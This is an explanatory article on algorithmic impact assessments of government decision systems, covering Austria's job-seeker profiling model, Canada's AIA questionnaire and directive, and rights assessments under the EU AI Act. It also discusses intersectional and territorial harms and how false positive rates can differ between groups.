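# Algorithmic impact assessment of government AI: gender, race, class and territory

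## What is an algorithmic impact assessment?

Public agencies in many countries use software to help decide whom to investigate, whom to support and whom to admit. The Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) announced one such system in October 2018. A statistical model would estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work, and the agency would use the estimate in deciding how much help to give that person.

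*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the design from official documents. The model sorted people into three groups. Group A had a better than 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months, group C had a less than 25% chance of finding six months' work within two years, and group B was everyone else. The AMS intended to concentrate its spending on group B, because in its experience expensive programmes did little to raise the hiring chances of the other two groups. People in group C would go to an outside institution for supervision.

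The inputs included age, education, health, citizenship, career history, the state of the regional labour market and gender. In the illustrative model that the developer published, being female lowered the score by 0.14, and care duties counted only for women. The head of the AMS defended this treatment of care duties by saying that they barely affected men's prospects in the data, and the agency maintained that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The developer used logistic regression, in which a deduction of 0.14 multiplies the odds of success by about 0.87. If the two-year model used the same deduction, a man with a 27% chance would be placed in group B, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 24% chance and be placed in group C.

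An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured procedure for identifying, recording and reducing consequences like these, normally before an agency starts to use a system. It covers automated decision systems, meaning any software, from a fixed rule to a learned model, that makes or supports an official decision about a person. In government, the deployer, the body that uses the system (here the AMS), is usually responsible for the assessment, rather than the company that built the system (here Synthesis GmbH). *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls AIA an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents, and notes that people often confuse it with auditing.

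### Data protection, audits and registers

The Austrian system did go through five years of litigation, but only over the legal basis for the data and who took the final decision. A system can pass on both points and still withdraw support from people who need it. In August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned the system because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the system did comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, since AMS advisers could override the score. However, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already deleted nearly all of the work, worth about 2.5 million euros, in 2020 and will not revive the project.

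The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. These assessments tend to look for misuse of the data. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study of impact assessment in several fields by a New York research institute, gives the example of Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, whose assessors worried about hackers, business interests and intelligence services getting hold of sensitive records. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute that set out one of the first full designs for an AIA, point to further differences. Organisations do not share data protection assessments with the public, and outside researchers and affected individuals have no built-in way to test or contest them. (The EU AI Act has since added a fundamental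 rights impact assessment, or FRIA, for certain deployers.)

An audit compares a system's behavior with a benchmark, such as a contract, a technical standard or a legal limit, and the auditor judges whether the gap is tolerable. Audits can supply much of the evidence for an AIA, but they don't settle who must act on it. Data & Society cites the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania screen calls. Separate teams examined it for statistical fairness, for its ethics and from a social science perspective. Their results often conflicted, and no body had the authority to reconcile them.

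A public register is simpler still, since it only has to list the systems in use. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep registers, and New York City published a directory of its agencies' tools in 2020. Registers let residents find out that a system exists, which most could not do before, but they need not include any assessment of the system.

### Descent from environmental law

Reisman and colleagues modelled the AIA on the environmental impact statement. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". Data & Society describes a case from 2014, when the oil company Anadarko applied to build dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the archaeological remains.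 They then compared the damage they expected from the project with that from two alternatives, a smaller project and no project. The Bureau of Land Management published the statement, took comments from anyone, and issued the permit.

Two features of this arrangement matter for software. The body that judges the statement is separate from the one that wants to build. The public can also go to court if the statement is inadequate, as happened with the Dakota Access oil pipeline. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that the second feature protects the first, because a regulator's standards drift toward the priorities of the developers it oversees when the public cannot challenge it.

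Reisman and colleagues concede that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making federal agencies more attentive to it and the public better informed. A more direct predecessor to their work was the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal, a year earlier, for impact statements on predictive policing.

### The process AI Now proposed

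The first of the 2018 design's five stages, pre-acquisition review, comes before the agency signs a contract, when officials and residents can still change the terms or refuse the system. The review has to cover gifts and grants as well as purchases. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

The agency next publishes its own definition of an automated decision system, along with the purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable of each system that fits. It also publishes a self-assessment of likely inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, the steps it will take in response, and a plan for letting outside researchers examine the system soon after launch (the report suggests within six months). The definition determines which systems are assessed. One that is too broad would require the agency to assess its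 spell-checker, while one copied from the GDPR's definition of profiling, which concerns individuals, may exclude software that predicts crime by location.

Anyone can then question the disclosures or offer new evidence during a comment period. In the next stage, the due process challenge, people can complain to an oversight body or go to court if the agency has hidden a system, accepted a vendor's sweeping claim of trade secrecy or overlooked a serious concern. A successful challenge can keep the system out of use. The last stage is renewal, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If neither the system nor its setting has changed, the assessment needs only a light update.

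Austria had some disclosure and outside scrutiny without an AIA. The developer published a description of the system before the planned launch, and oversight bodies and campaigners sent questions for months. But the full system had 96 models, and the developer reported precision figures for only nine selected populations. A plan for researcher access would have let outsiders check the rest.

An important difference from environmental impact assessment is that the agency that wants the system also writes the assessment, and it needs no permitting body's approval to launch unless somebody complains. Reisman and colleagues saw a related weakness in the outside reviews, which could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities. They suggested funding the reviews through an independent office like an inspector general's.

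### Ten components for comparing assessments

Data & Society examined impact assessments for the environment, privacy, data protection, human rights and municipal budgets, and found ten parts common to all of them. The institute declined to recommend a single arrangement of these parts for algorithms. Its list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about any assessment.

| Component | Question to ask | One way it fails |
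|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm stands behind the assessment? | The law is vague, or agencies lack the staff to comply |
| Actors and forum | Who must answer for the system, and to whom? | One institution fills both roles |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment? | Broad exemptions let agencies avoid it |
| Time frame | Does it happen before use, after use or repeatedly? | It comes before the design is firm, or after the damage |
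| Public access | Who can read the results? | Officials withhold them, or only specialists can follow them |
| Public consultation | Who gives evidence, and can it change anything? | Officials consult for form's sake |
| Method | How do assessors estimate the consequences? | A closed checklist misses new kinds of harm |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independent are they? | They depend on the goodwill of the industry they assess |
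| Impacts | What do assessors measure, and against which alternative? | The common yardstick leaves some harms out |
| Harms and redress | What can injured people obtain? | They have no way to report a harm that assessors missed |

In this vocabulary, an impact is a measurable stand-in for a harm. For example, the gap in a hiring program's error rates between men and women is an impact that stands in for the harm of being unfairly excluded from the job.

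Existing schemes differ most in the row on actors and forum. The Wyoming driller answered to a federal bureau that could refuse the permit, while a company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself decides which findings to act on. Government AIAs are often closer to the second case. Canada's, for example, is a questionnaire that agencies complete themselves. Data & Society adds that AIAs attached to government purchasing address secrecy most directly. They give residents grounds to protest or sue over a discriminatory system, but don't necessarily detect the discrimination.

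### Intersectional harm, class and territory

Assessors also have to choose which groups to compare, and comparing people by one characteristic at a time can miss a harm. This argument comes from employment law. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), five Black women challenged a seniority-based layoff rule in the United States District Court in eastern Missouri. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it cut staff in a recession. The court agreed to consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It reasoned that the seniority rule did not perpetuate past sex discrimination because the company had employed women well before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against General Motors.

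In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticized this reasoning as a "single-axis" framework. The court had in effect defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men. Under those definitions, the law protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of either group. Crenshaw called the combined experience intersectionality. Intersectional harm is harm people suffer because of a combination of characteristics.

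Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts had ruled differently. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that Title VII, the US law against job discrimination, does protect Black women. But she argued that even the more sympathetic judges treated such claims as departures from a standard case. The Missouri court's fear that "permutation and combination" would generate new protected classes without limit is harder to dismiss, and anyone who tests software faces the same difficulty. Six of the Austrian model's characteristics (gender, age, citizenship, education, health and region) yield 540 combinations, and some may contain very few people. Crenshaw found the same problem of small numbers in Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, where the court let the plaintiff rely only on statistics about Black women. There were so few Black women that promoting two would have brought their share of supervisors up to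 the expected level.

Besides small numbers, a model's design can be an obstacle. The Austrian model gave each characteristic a fixed number of points and added them up. So within any one of the 96 models, being a woman lowered the score by the same amount for a 25-year-old Austrian graduate as for a 55-year-old from outside the EU who had left school early. The only combination the developers clearly built in was gender and care duties, which counted only for women.

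Class, meaning economic position as shaped by work, income, schooling and housing, belongs in the same analysis. Crenshaw observed that courts tend to view race discrimination in terms of Black people who are privileged by sex or class. Title VII does not list class as a protected characteristic, and an agency may hold no record called "class". But the Austrian model included education, occupational sector and employment history, which together describe much of a person's class position.

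Territory means the place where people live, together with its services, its history and the communities' claims to it. An assessment can describe the physical place in great detail and still leave out the rest. Reisman and colleagues recount a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to predict that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents obtained a multi-million-dollar settlement. The Austrian model reduced place to one of five grades, based on the number of people registering at the local job centre relative to the number leaving it for work.

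### Base rate, false positive rate and proxy

An invented example, based on the Austrian system, shows how place can affect a score. Two districts, North and South, have 1,000 job seekers each. The system predicts who won't find lasting work within two years and puts them in group C, where they get less support.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find lasting work | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, in group C | 120 | 240 |
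| Found lasting work | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, in group C by mistake | 40 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs or is recorded. Here it is 20% in North and 40% in South. The false positive rate is the share the system flags among people for whom the prediction is not true. It is 5% in North (40 out of 800) and 13% in South (80 out of 600). Precision, the share of people placed in group C who belong there, is three out of four in both districts. The Austrian developer chose to publish precision, which for group C ranged from 81% to 86% depending on the province. Even when precision is similar, people who would have found work can lose support by mistake much more often in one group than in another.

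A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one and may carry group differences. Suppose the system does not record who is a migrant, but migrants make up three quarters of South's job seekers and a quarter of North's, and have the same job prospects as their neighbours. Among people who would have found work, the system then wrongly flags about 11% of migrants and 7% of everyone else, because district acts as a proxy for migrant status. Allhutter and colleagues feared that Austria's regional grade could act as a similar proxy for minority ethnic groups.

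The AMS responded that it had set the cut-offs so that errors would tend to fall in group B, where support was greatest, and advisers could depart from the score. But the agency's own actions partly determine the base rate. If people in group C receive less help and therefore find less work, the base rate for South will be higher in the next round of data, and a model fitted to those data will give its residents even lower scores.

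## How does Canada's questionnaire score a system?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019. It requires a department to complete an AIA before using an automated decision system, publish the result, and meet duties that increase with the risk. The Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, built the AIA as an online questionnaire. Officials fill it in when they begin designing a system and again shortly before launch, and they publish the second set of answers. The answers add up to a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact).

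### How the answers become a score

The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

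| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy, use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision, such as benefits or immigration |
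| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, possible bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Someone filling in the form for the Austrian job-seeker model would have to declare that it used a protected characteristic, gender, and explain why. They would also have to say whether anyone had checked the other variables, including the regional grade, for proxies. They would then rate the possible effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests, each on a four-step scale, and justify each rating in writing. Another rating covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, who in Austria would include employable people placed in group C.

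Two officials could describe the same harm in the same words but get different scores because one rated it "moderate" and the other "high".

The points add up, and no single answer guarantees a minimum level. The impact and decision areas together carry 60 points, so a system with the worst possible answers in both and no points elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. A system with no points for data could score at most 67%, which is Level III, however serious its effects. Real systems seldom score zero in a whole area. But data carries slightly more weight than impact, so a simple rule applied to a few harmless-looking facts can score lower than a complicated model that does the same harm.

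### The deduction for mitigation

Of the 75 mitigation points, 10 are for consultation and 65 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if a department earns at least 60 points, or 80% of the total. Points above 60 don't increase the deduction.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, and its department has taken every other mitigation measure but consulted nobody.

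| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 ÷ 169 | 53%, Level III |
| Mitigation score | (0 + 65) ÷ 75 | 87%, above the threshold |
| Deduction | 90 × 0.85 | 76.5 points |
| Current score | 76.5 ÷ 169 | 45%, Level II |

The deduction lowers the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary. It moves a system with about 129 to 149 points from Level IV to Level III, one with about 86 to 99 from III to II, and one with about 44 to 49 from II to I.

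According to the Secretariat, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not change the level, and only a new AIA can do that. But the department's answers about mitigation have already helped to set the level. At the design stage those answers are promises, in which officials say what they will do about bias, privacy and appeals. In the version they complete before launch, they report what they have done. A department that has broken its promises can then lose the deduction for mitigation and end up at a higher level than it planned for.

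### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the 2023 directive alongside a draft revision. The table below takes its requirements for human decisions and approval from the draft, and the number of reviewers from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Can the system decide alone? | Who approves its use |
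|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Yes | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Yes | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | No, a human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | No, a human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The assistant deputy minister here is the senior official in charge of the program that would use the system. The 2023 text required no special approval at Levels I and II, but it had the same rule on human decisions as the draft.

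From Level II upward, the draft also requires the department to give anyone it refuses a benefit or service a detailed explanation that includes the main factors behind the system's output. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general account of how the system works. The draft would require public notice at every level, whereas the 2023 text exempted Level I.

In the worked example, the deduction removes the requirements for a human to make the final decision and for the department's head to give approval. The requirements for expert review and for explaining refusals remain. How much protection is lost depends on how the humans would have used their power. The Austrian agency also let its advisers make the final decision, but that rule alone would not have changed anyone's score.

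No score disqualifies a system. Even if a system scores 100%, the department may go ahead with it by meeting the Level IV conditions and getting the agreement of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Officials state whether they considered a process without automation and why they preferred the system. They must also describe the consequence of not deploying it. The listed answers are that the service could not be delivered, would be late, would be too expensive, would be of lower quality or would miss its targets. An official who thinks little would be lost has to choose "other".

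### Which consultations the directive requires

The department in the example consulted nobody and still scored five points above the threshold. Any requirement to consult must therefore come from the directive itself. Both the 2023 text and the draft require a department to consult its legal services at the concept stage and, from Level II up, the qualified experts who review the system. Neither requires it to consult the people the system will help make decisions about.

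In its guidance, the Secretariat advises officials to bring in their privacy office and their diversity and inclusion specialists, all of whom work for the government. The peer review guide recommends including people from affected groups "where possible".

The consultation questions put some pressure on a department to consult, even though skipping consultation has little effect on its score. Officials name the groups they have engaged, from a list that includes clients, unions, and Indigenous organizations, Elders and leadership. They state separately whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will affect adversely. If they did not, they have to explain why in the published assessment. They also record any significant concerns about matters such as fairness or surveillance, and what they did in response.

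### Gender-based Analysis Plus

Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus) is the Canadian government's method for working out how its decisions affect different groups of people. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes it as an intersectional analysis that covers sex, gender, age, disability, education, ethnicity, economic status, geography, language, race, religion and sexual orientation. This includes class and place, at least as economic status and geography. The AIA has included questions based on GBA Plus since 2023.

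The main obligation comes from the directive, which requires a GBA Plus at Level II and above. Under the draft revision, the department must assess how the system, its data and the final decision might affect different population groups, and explain how it will address the risks. The draft recommends data broken down by gender and other intersecting factors such as age, disability and race. If such data do not exist, the department only has to identify the gap.

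GBA Plus also appears among the mitigation questions, where officials state whether they have carried out the analysis on the system's data and whether the findings are public. The directive does not require them to publish the findings, so outsiders may learn that an analysis exists but be able to read at most a summary of it.

### The intersectional question

In a separate question in the impact area, officials state before launch whether they have assessed "system performance for clients with a range of personal and intersectional identity factors". The examples given are gender, age, race, language, ethnicity and disability. They do not include economic status or geography, although departments can add them.

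If officials answer yes, they state whether they found differences, whether the differences are justified, and whether they have dealt with the later consequences. They also describe the differences and any remedy. If they answer no, they explain why and describe what they have done instead. At the design stage, they only need to say whether and how they will make the assessment.

This question improves on a form that treats gender and race separately, but it leaves the department to decide which combinations to test, how many people a group must contain and which measure of performance to use. In the earlier example of North and South, a department that compared precision could truthfully report no difference, while one that compared false positive rates would find a large one.

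The department also decides what counts as justified. The Austrian agency could have answered yes to that question too, since it believed the lower scores for women accurately reflected the labour market.

### When officials do not know the answer

The Secretariat instructs officials who do not know an answer to "select the lowest score option for the question". A department that is unsure whether it has a safeguard therefore gets no credit for it, but not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the system look safer.

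Suppose a system would score 50 points, which is 30% or Level II, if its officials knew everything about it. If they do not know the answers that account for 8 of those points, the score falls to 42, which is 25% or Level I. The system then needs neither a GBA Plus nor an outside reviewer, although a reviewer is the person most likely to notice what the officials missed.

Some features of the process limit the problem. Officials know more when they repeat the assessment before launch, and the Secretariat can ask them for documentary evidence. A few questions, including one on whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination, let officials answer "unsure" but require an explanation, so readers can at least see what is unknown. A simple correction would be to give unknown answers the highest risk score instead, so that departments had a reason to find out.

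### Self-assessment and peer review

The department that wants a system answers all of these questions about it. According to the Secretariat, the AIA is meant to help departments understand and manage their own risks, and it works best when people who know the program, its clients, the data and the technology complete it together. Most of those people work for the department. The directive also makes a senior official, the assistant deputy minister, responsible for completing the AIA. An outside assessor would have to gather the same facts from the same staff, and the department might come to see the risks as someone else's responsibility.

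The assistant deputy minister also runs the program that stands to benefit, so peer review is meant to add some independence. Reviewers must have at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. They first check the AIA against the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, but they don't have to reproduce the system's outputs.

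However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The Government of Canada's guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, yet contracted vendors are among the eligible experts. Reviewers disclose their conflicts to the department, which judges whether those conflicts can be managed. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister "for consideration" before the system launches, but they cannot stop the launch. The department must publish either the full report or a plain-language summary, so a critical review can embarrass it. The guide also encourages the department to publish its response.

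Outside the department, the Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences under federal financial law. The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge the decision they received, but it creates no procedure for the public to challenge the AIA itself. Such a procedure was a central part of AI Now's 2018 design.

The government has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review, the reasons for automation and the timing of AIA publication among the directive's challenges and risks. Deshaies also told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of the assessments had improved over their first five years. This is an insider's judgment, and it would be more convincing if someone independent had compared early and later assessments.

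### General-purpose assistants and agents

A questionnaire about "the system" suits software with one job. Many officials now use assistants that can summarize a file, draft a letter or recommend a decision, and agents that carry out several such steps on their own. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers these tools according to their use. The directive applies when a system replaces or assists human judgment in making an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies whether the software uses generative AI or a short list of rules, and whether or not an officer makes the final decision.

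A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer is therefore covered, while one that directs a member of the public to the right website is not. Using a generative AI assistant to summarize a news article for colleagues does not require an AIA, but using the same assistant to summarize a client's information for an officer deciding on eligibility does.

The guide does not mention agents by name, but it covers systems that make one or more of the decisions leading to the final one, as many agents do. An agent that collected an applicant's records, judged which were relevant and passed a recommendation to an officer would fit that description in at least two of those steps. An agent that only checked whether the applicant had filled in every box would not fit it.

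The harder problem is noticing that a use has changed. Departments must complete a new AIA after a significant modification, such as upgraded analytical abilities, a different client population or a new service. Somebody has to commission such a change to a purpose-built system, but an officer can change the use of a general-purpose assistant by pasting in a client's file, and the supplier can upgrade the model without the department requesting it. The directive would still apply, but no procurement or redesign would prompt anyone to start the assessment.

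The directive covers roughly 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces. It exempts systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly changed, and systems used only for research or testing. It also does not cover national security systems, although the government asks departments to comply as far as they safely can.

### Assessments and the federal AI register

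In November 2025 Canada's federal government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and classed 86% of the systems as internal. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. About 21% used personal information, and the entries for another 24% did not specify the data.

A fair measure of compliance would start from the systems in production that support decisions about people, and check whether each has an AIA. Dividing the number of published AIAs by the 409 systems in the register would not give an accurate rate, because the register includes systems that don't need an AIA and may omit some that do. Some of the listed systems are still in development, so their departments do not yet have to publish an AIA, and others are research and office tools that may never need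 one. The register also includes a fraud detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover. A simple rule-based system, on the other hand, can require an AIA without being AI, and so might never appear in the register.

The 86% figure also needs care, because "internal" describes who operates a system, and an internal system can still affect people outside the government. One entry describes a tool that highlights essential details for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Only officials use it, but it presents client information to a decision-maker, which the scope guide lists as an example of a covered use.

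Das and colleagues argue that the register makes AI look like a reliable tool rather than decision-making that people might contest. In many entries, departments promise speed or accuracy without mentioning possible errors, and few entries explain how staff learn to interpret the output or when they should overrule it. The researchers studied the descriptions, not the systems at work, so their findings concern what the government discloses. A department may train its staff well but leave this out of the register.

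The register describes a machine learning tool for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, that identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool add that it scored 30, at Level I, under an earlier version of the questionnaire. They also report that staff check a random selection of those claims by hand, and that officers carry out the recalculation if a client asks about the file.

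If the tool wrongly predicts that a claim will not change, the mistake would come to light only if the claim is picked for a spot check or the claimant asks for a recalculation. Some people are less likely to ask, perhaps because they are ill, speak neither English nor French well, or do not know that they can. A GBA Plus could examine who these people are, but the directive does not require one at Level I.

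## What do rights-based assessments require?

Canada's questionnaire turns facts about a system into points, while a rights-based assessment begins with legal rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and social assistance. Officials work out which of these rights the system would restrict and, in the fuller versions, whether the system's purpose justifies the restriction.

Suppose a Dutch town pays social assistance to 10,000 households and plans to buy a machine-learning model that ranks them by how likely they are to be overpaid. Each year caseworkers would investigate the 500 highest-ranked households, read their bank statements and suspend their payments until the investigation ended. The town and its figures are invented, but the rules it would have to follow are real.

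### What Article 27 covers

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in 2026.

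These high-risk systems are the ones listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. The town's model is on the list because a public authority would use it to evaluate who is entitled to an essential benefit. Only one area of Annex III, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, is exempt from the FRIA.

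The Act covers only AI, and its recitals exclude systems that follow rules written entirely by people, so the town could use a fixed scoring rule to flag the same households without a FRIA. A supplier can also declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Suppliers cannot do this for systems that profile people, as the town's model does.

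The assessment has six elements.

| Element of Article 27(1) | What the town would describe |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | How a high rank leads to an investigation, and who can suspend a payment |
| (b) Period and frequency | A new ranking every year for three years |
| (c) People affected | Recipients and their children, with any groups especially exposed |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | Wrongful suspension, and a higher error rate for some groups, given what the supplier has disclosed |
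| (e) Human oversight | How caseworkers check and overrule the ranking |
| (f) Response if harm occurs | Back payments, internal responsibilities and a complaints procedure |

None of the six elements requires the town to explain why it needs the model, whether a gentler method would work, or whether it should go ahead. Element (f) concerns what happens once things have gone wrong. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, urged the Commission to stress that FRIAs exist primarily to prevent violations, and to require that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from people who have it. The town also chooses the groups in element (c), so it could list women and migrants without considering migrant women. It does not have to consult any of these groups, although several organisations have proposed that it should.

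In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or a supplier's assessment. This saves work, but an assessment written for a large city with a staffed complaints office may not describe the risks in a small town without one. If any of the six elements changes, the deployer has to update the information.

The town must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its permission to start. The Act's list of maximum fines includes breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law. Equality bodies and other public defenders of rights can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.

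### Police and migration authorities

Police forces and migration authorities have to carry out FRIAs like other public bodies, but they are mostly exempt from publicity requirements. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has required a completed FRIA before police can be authorised to use live facial recognition in public places.

The Act does not require any deployer to publish its full FRIA, but Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings. Anyone can read these entries except those on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which omit the summary and go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. So a resident could read about the risks of the town's benefits model but not about those of a police model that ranked the same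 households. The 2026 amendments did not change this.

A narrower exemption may excuse a deployer from reporting its FRIA, though not from doing one. It applies when a market surveillance authority uses Article 46(1) to approve a system before the usual conformity checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. Systems that governments use exclusively for national security fall outside the Act altogether, even though an intelligence service and a border agency may well use similar software.

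Secrecy is reasonable where a description would help people evade an investigation. But the restricted section also withholds summaries that would not create that risk, such as a finding that a translation tool for asylum interviews makes more errors in one language than in another.

### The delay and the unfinished template

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, confirms the new date.

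Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duty sooner. If the town launched its model in November 2027, it could use the model for more than two and a half years without a FRIA. AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they were in use before August 2027.

Deployers will have to use a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office published a draft on 16 November 2026, written with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The questions follow the six elements of Article 27. The final version will also be available as an online form.

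The 2026 amendments let deployers copy or cross-reference relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment in their rights assessment, so the town does not have to describe the same caseworkers and records twice. The risk is that the data protection assessment then determines what the rights assessment considers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, by the legal scholar Mantelero (2026), advises researchers who apply for EU funding, but the Commission does not treat it as official guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero argues that data protection assessments give little attention to other rights in practice, and that their categories obscure the reasons for a decision about those rights.

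### What other governments make compulsory

The EU attaches its duty to a list of AI uses. Other schemes start from equality law, internal government rules or a voluntary method.

| Scheme | Stage reached | What it makes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| UK public sector equality duty | In force since 2011 | "Due regard" to equality in everything a public authority does |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025, with a deadline of April 2026 for agencies | A written impact assessment before an agency uses "high-impact" AI |
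| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | Adopted in November 2024 | Nothing by itself |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber of Deputies | An algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, if enacted |

The British duty is the broadest of these and the least specific. It applies to any tool, from a spreadsheet to a neural network, and people can challenge an authority's compliance in court, as a campaigner successfully did over police facial recognition in the Bridges case. Authorities in England don't have to produce an assessment in any particular form, whereas Scottish and Welsh rules require equality impact assessments. The duty covers sex, race, disability and other protected characteristics, but not class. Scotland and Wales have a separate duty on socio-economic disadvantage, which applies to strategic decisions.

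The US memorandum specifies the required documentation in more detail. An agency must record the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the results of a review by someone who did not develop it. The agency must also test the system before use, monitor it, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Its chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system with a written justification. The memorandum dropped a separate step in the 2024 rules it replaced, which was for finding and reducing discrimination between groups.

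HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users analyse the context, engage the people affected, rate the risks and plan how to reduce them. It supports the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires the states that join it to manage such risks but lets them choose how. The Brazilian bill would require more openness than Article 27 because it would make an assessment's conclusions public, except for trade secrets.

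### The Dutch assessment, step by step

The Dutch government's Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA) contains the justification that Article 27 leaves out. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), marks the questions that correspond to Article 27. It also covers algorithms that are not AI, so the town could not avoid it by switching to a fixed scoring rule. The ministry recommends the IAMA but does not require agencies to use it, although the Dutch parliament asked for a binding requirement in 2022.

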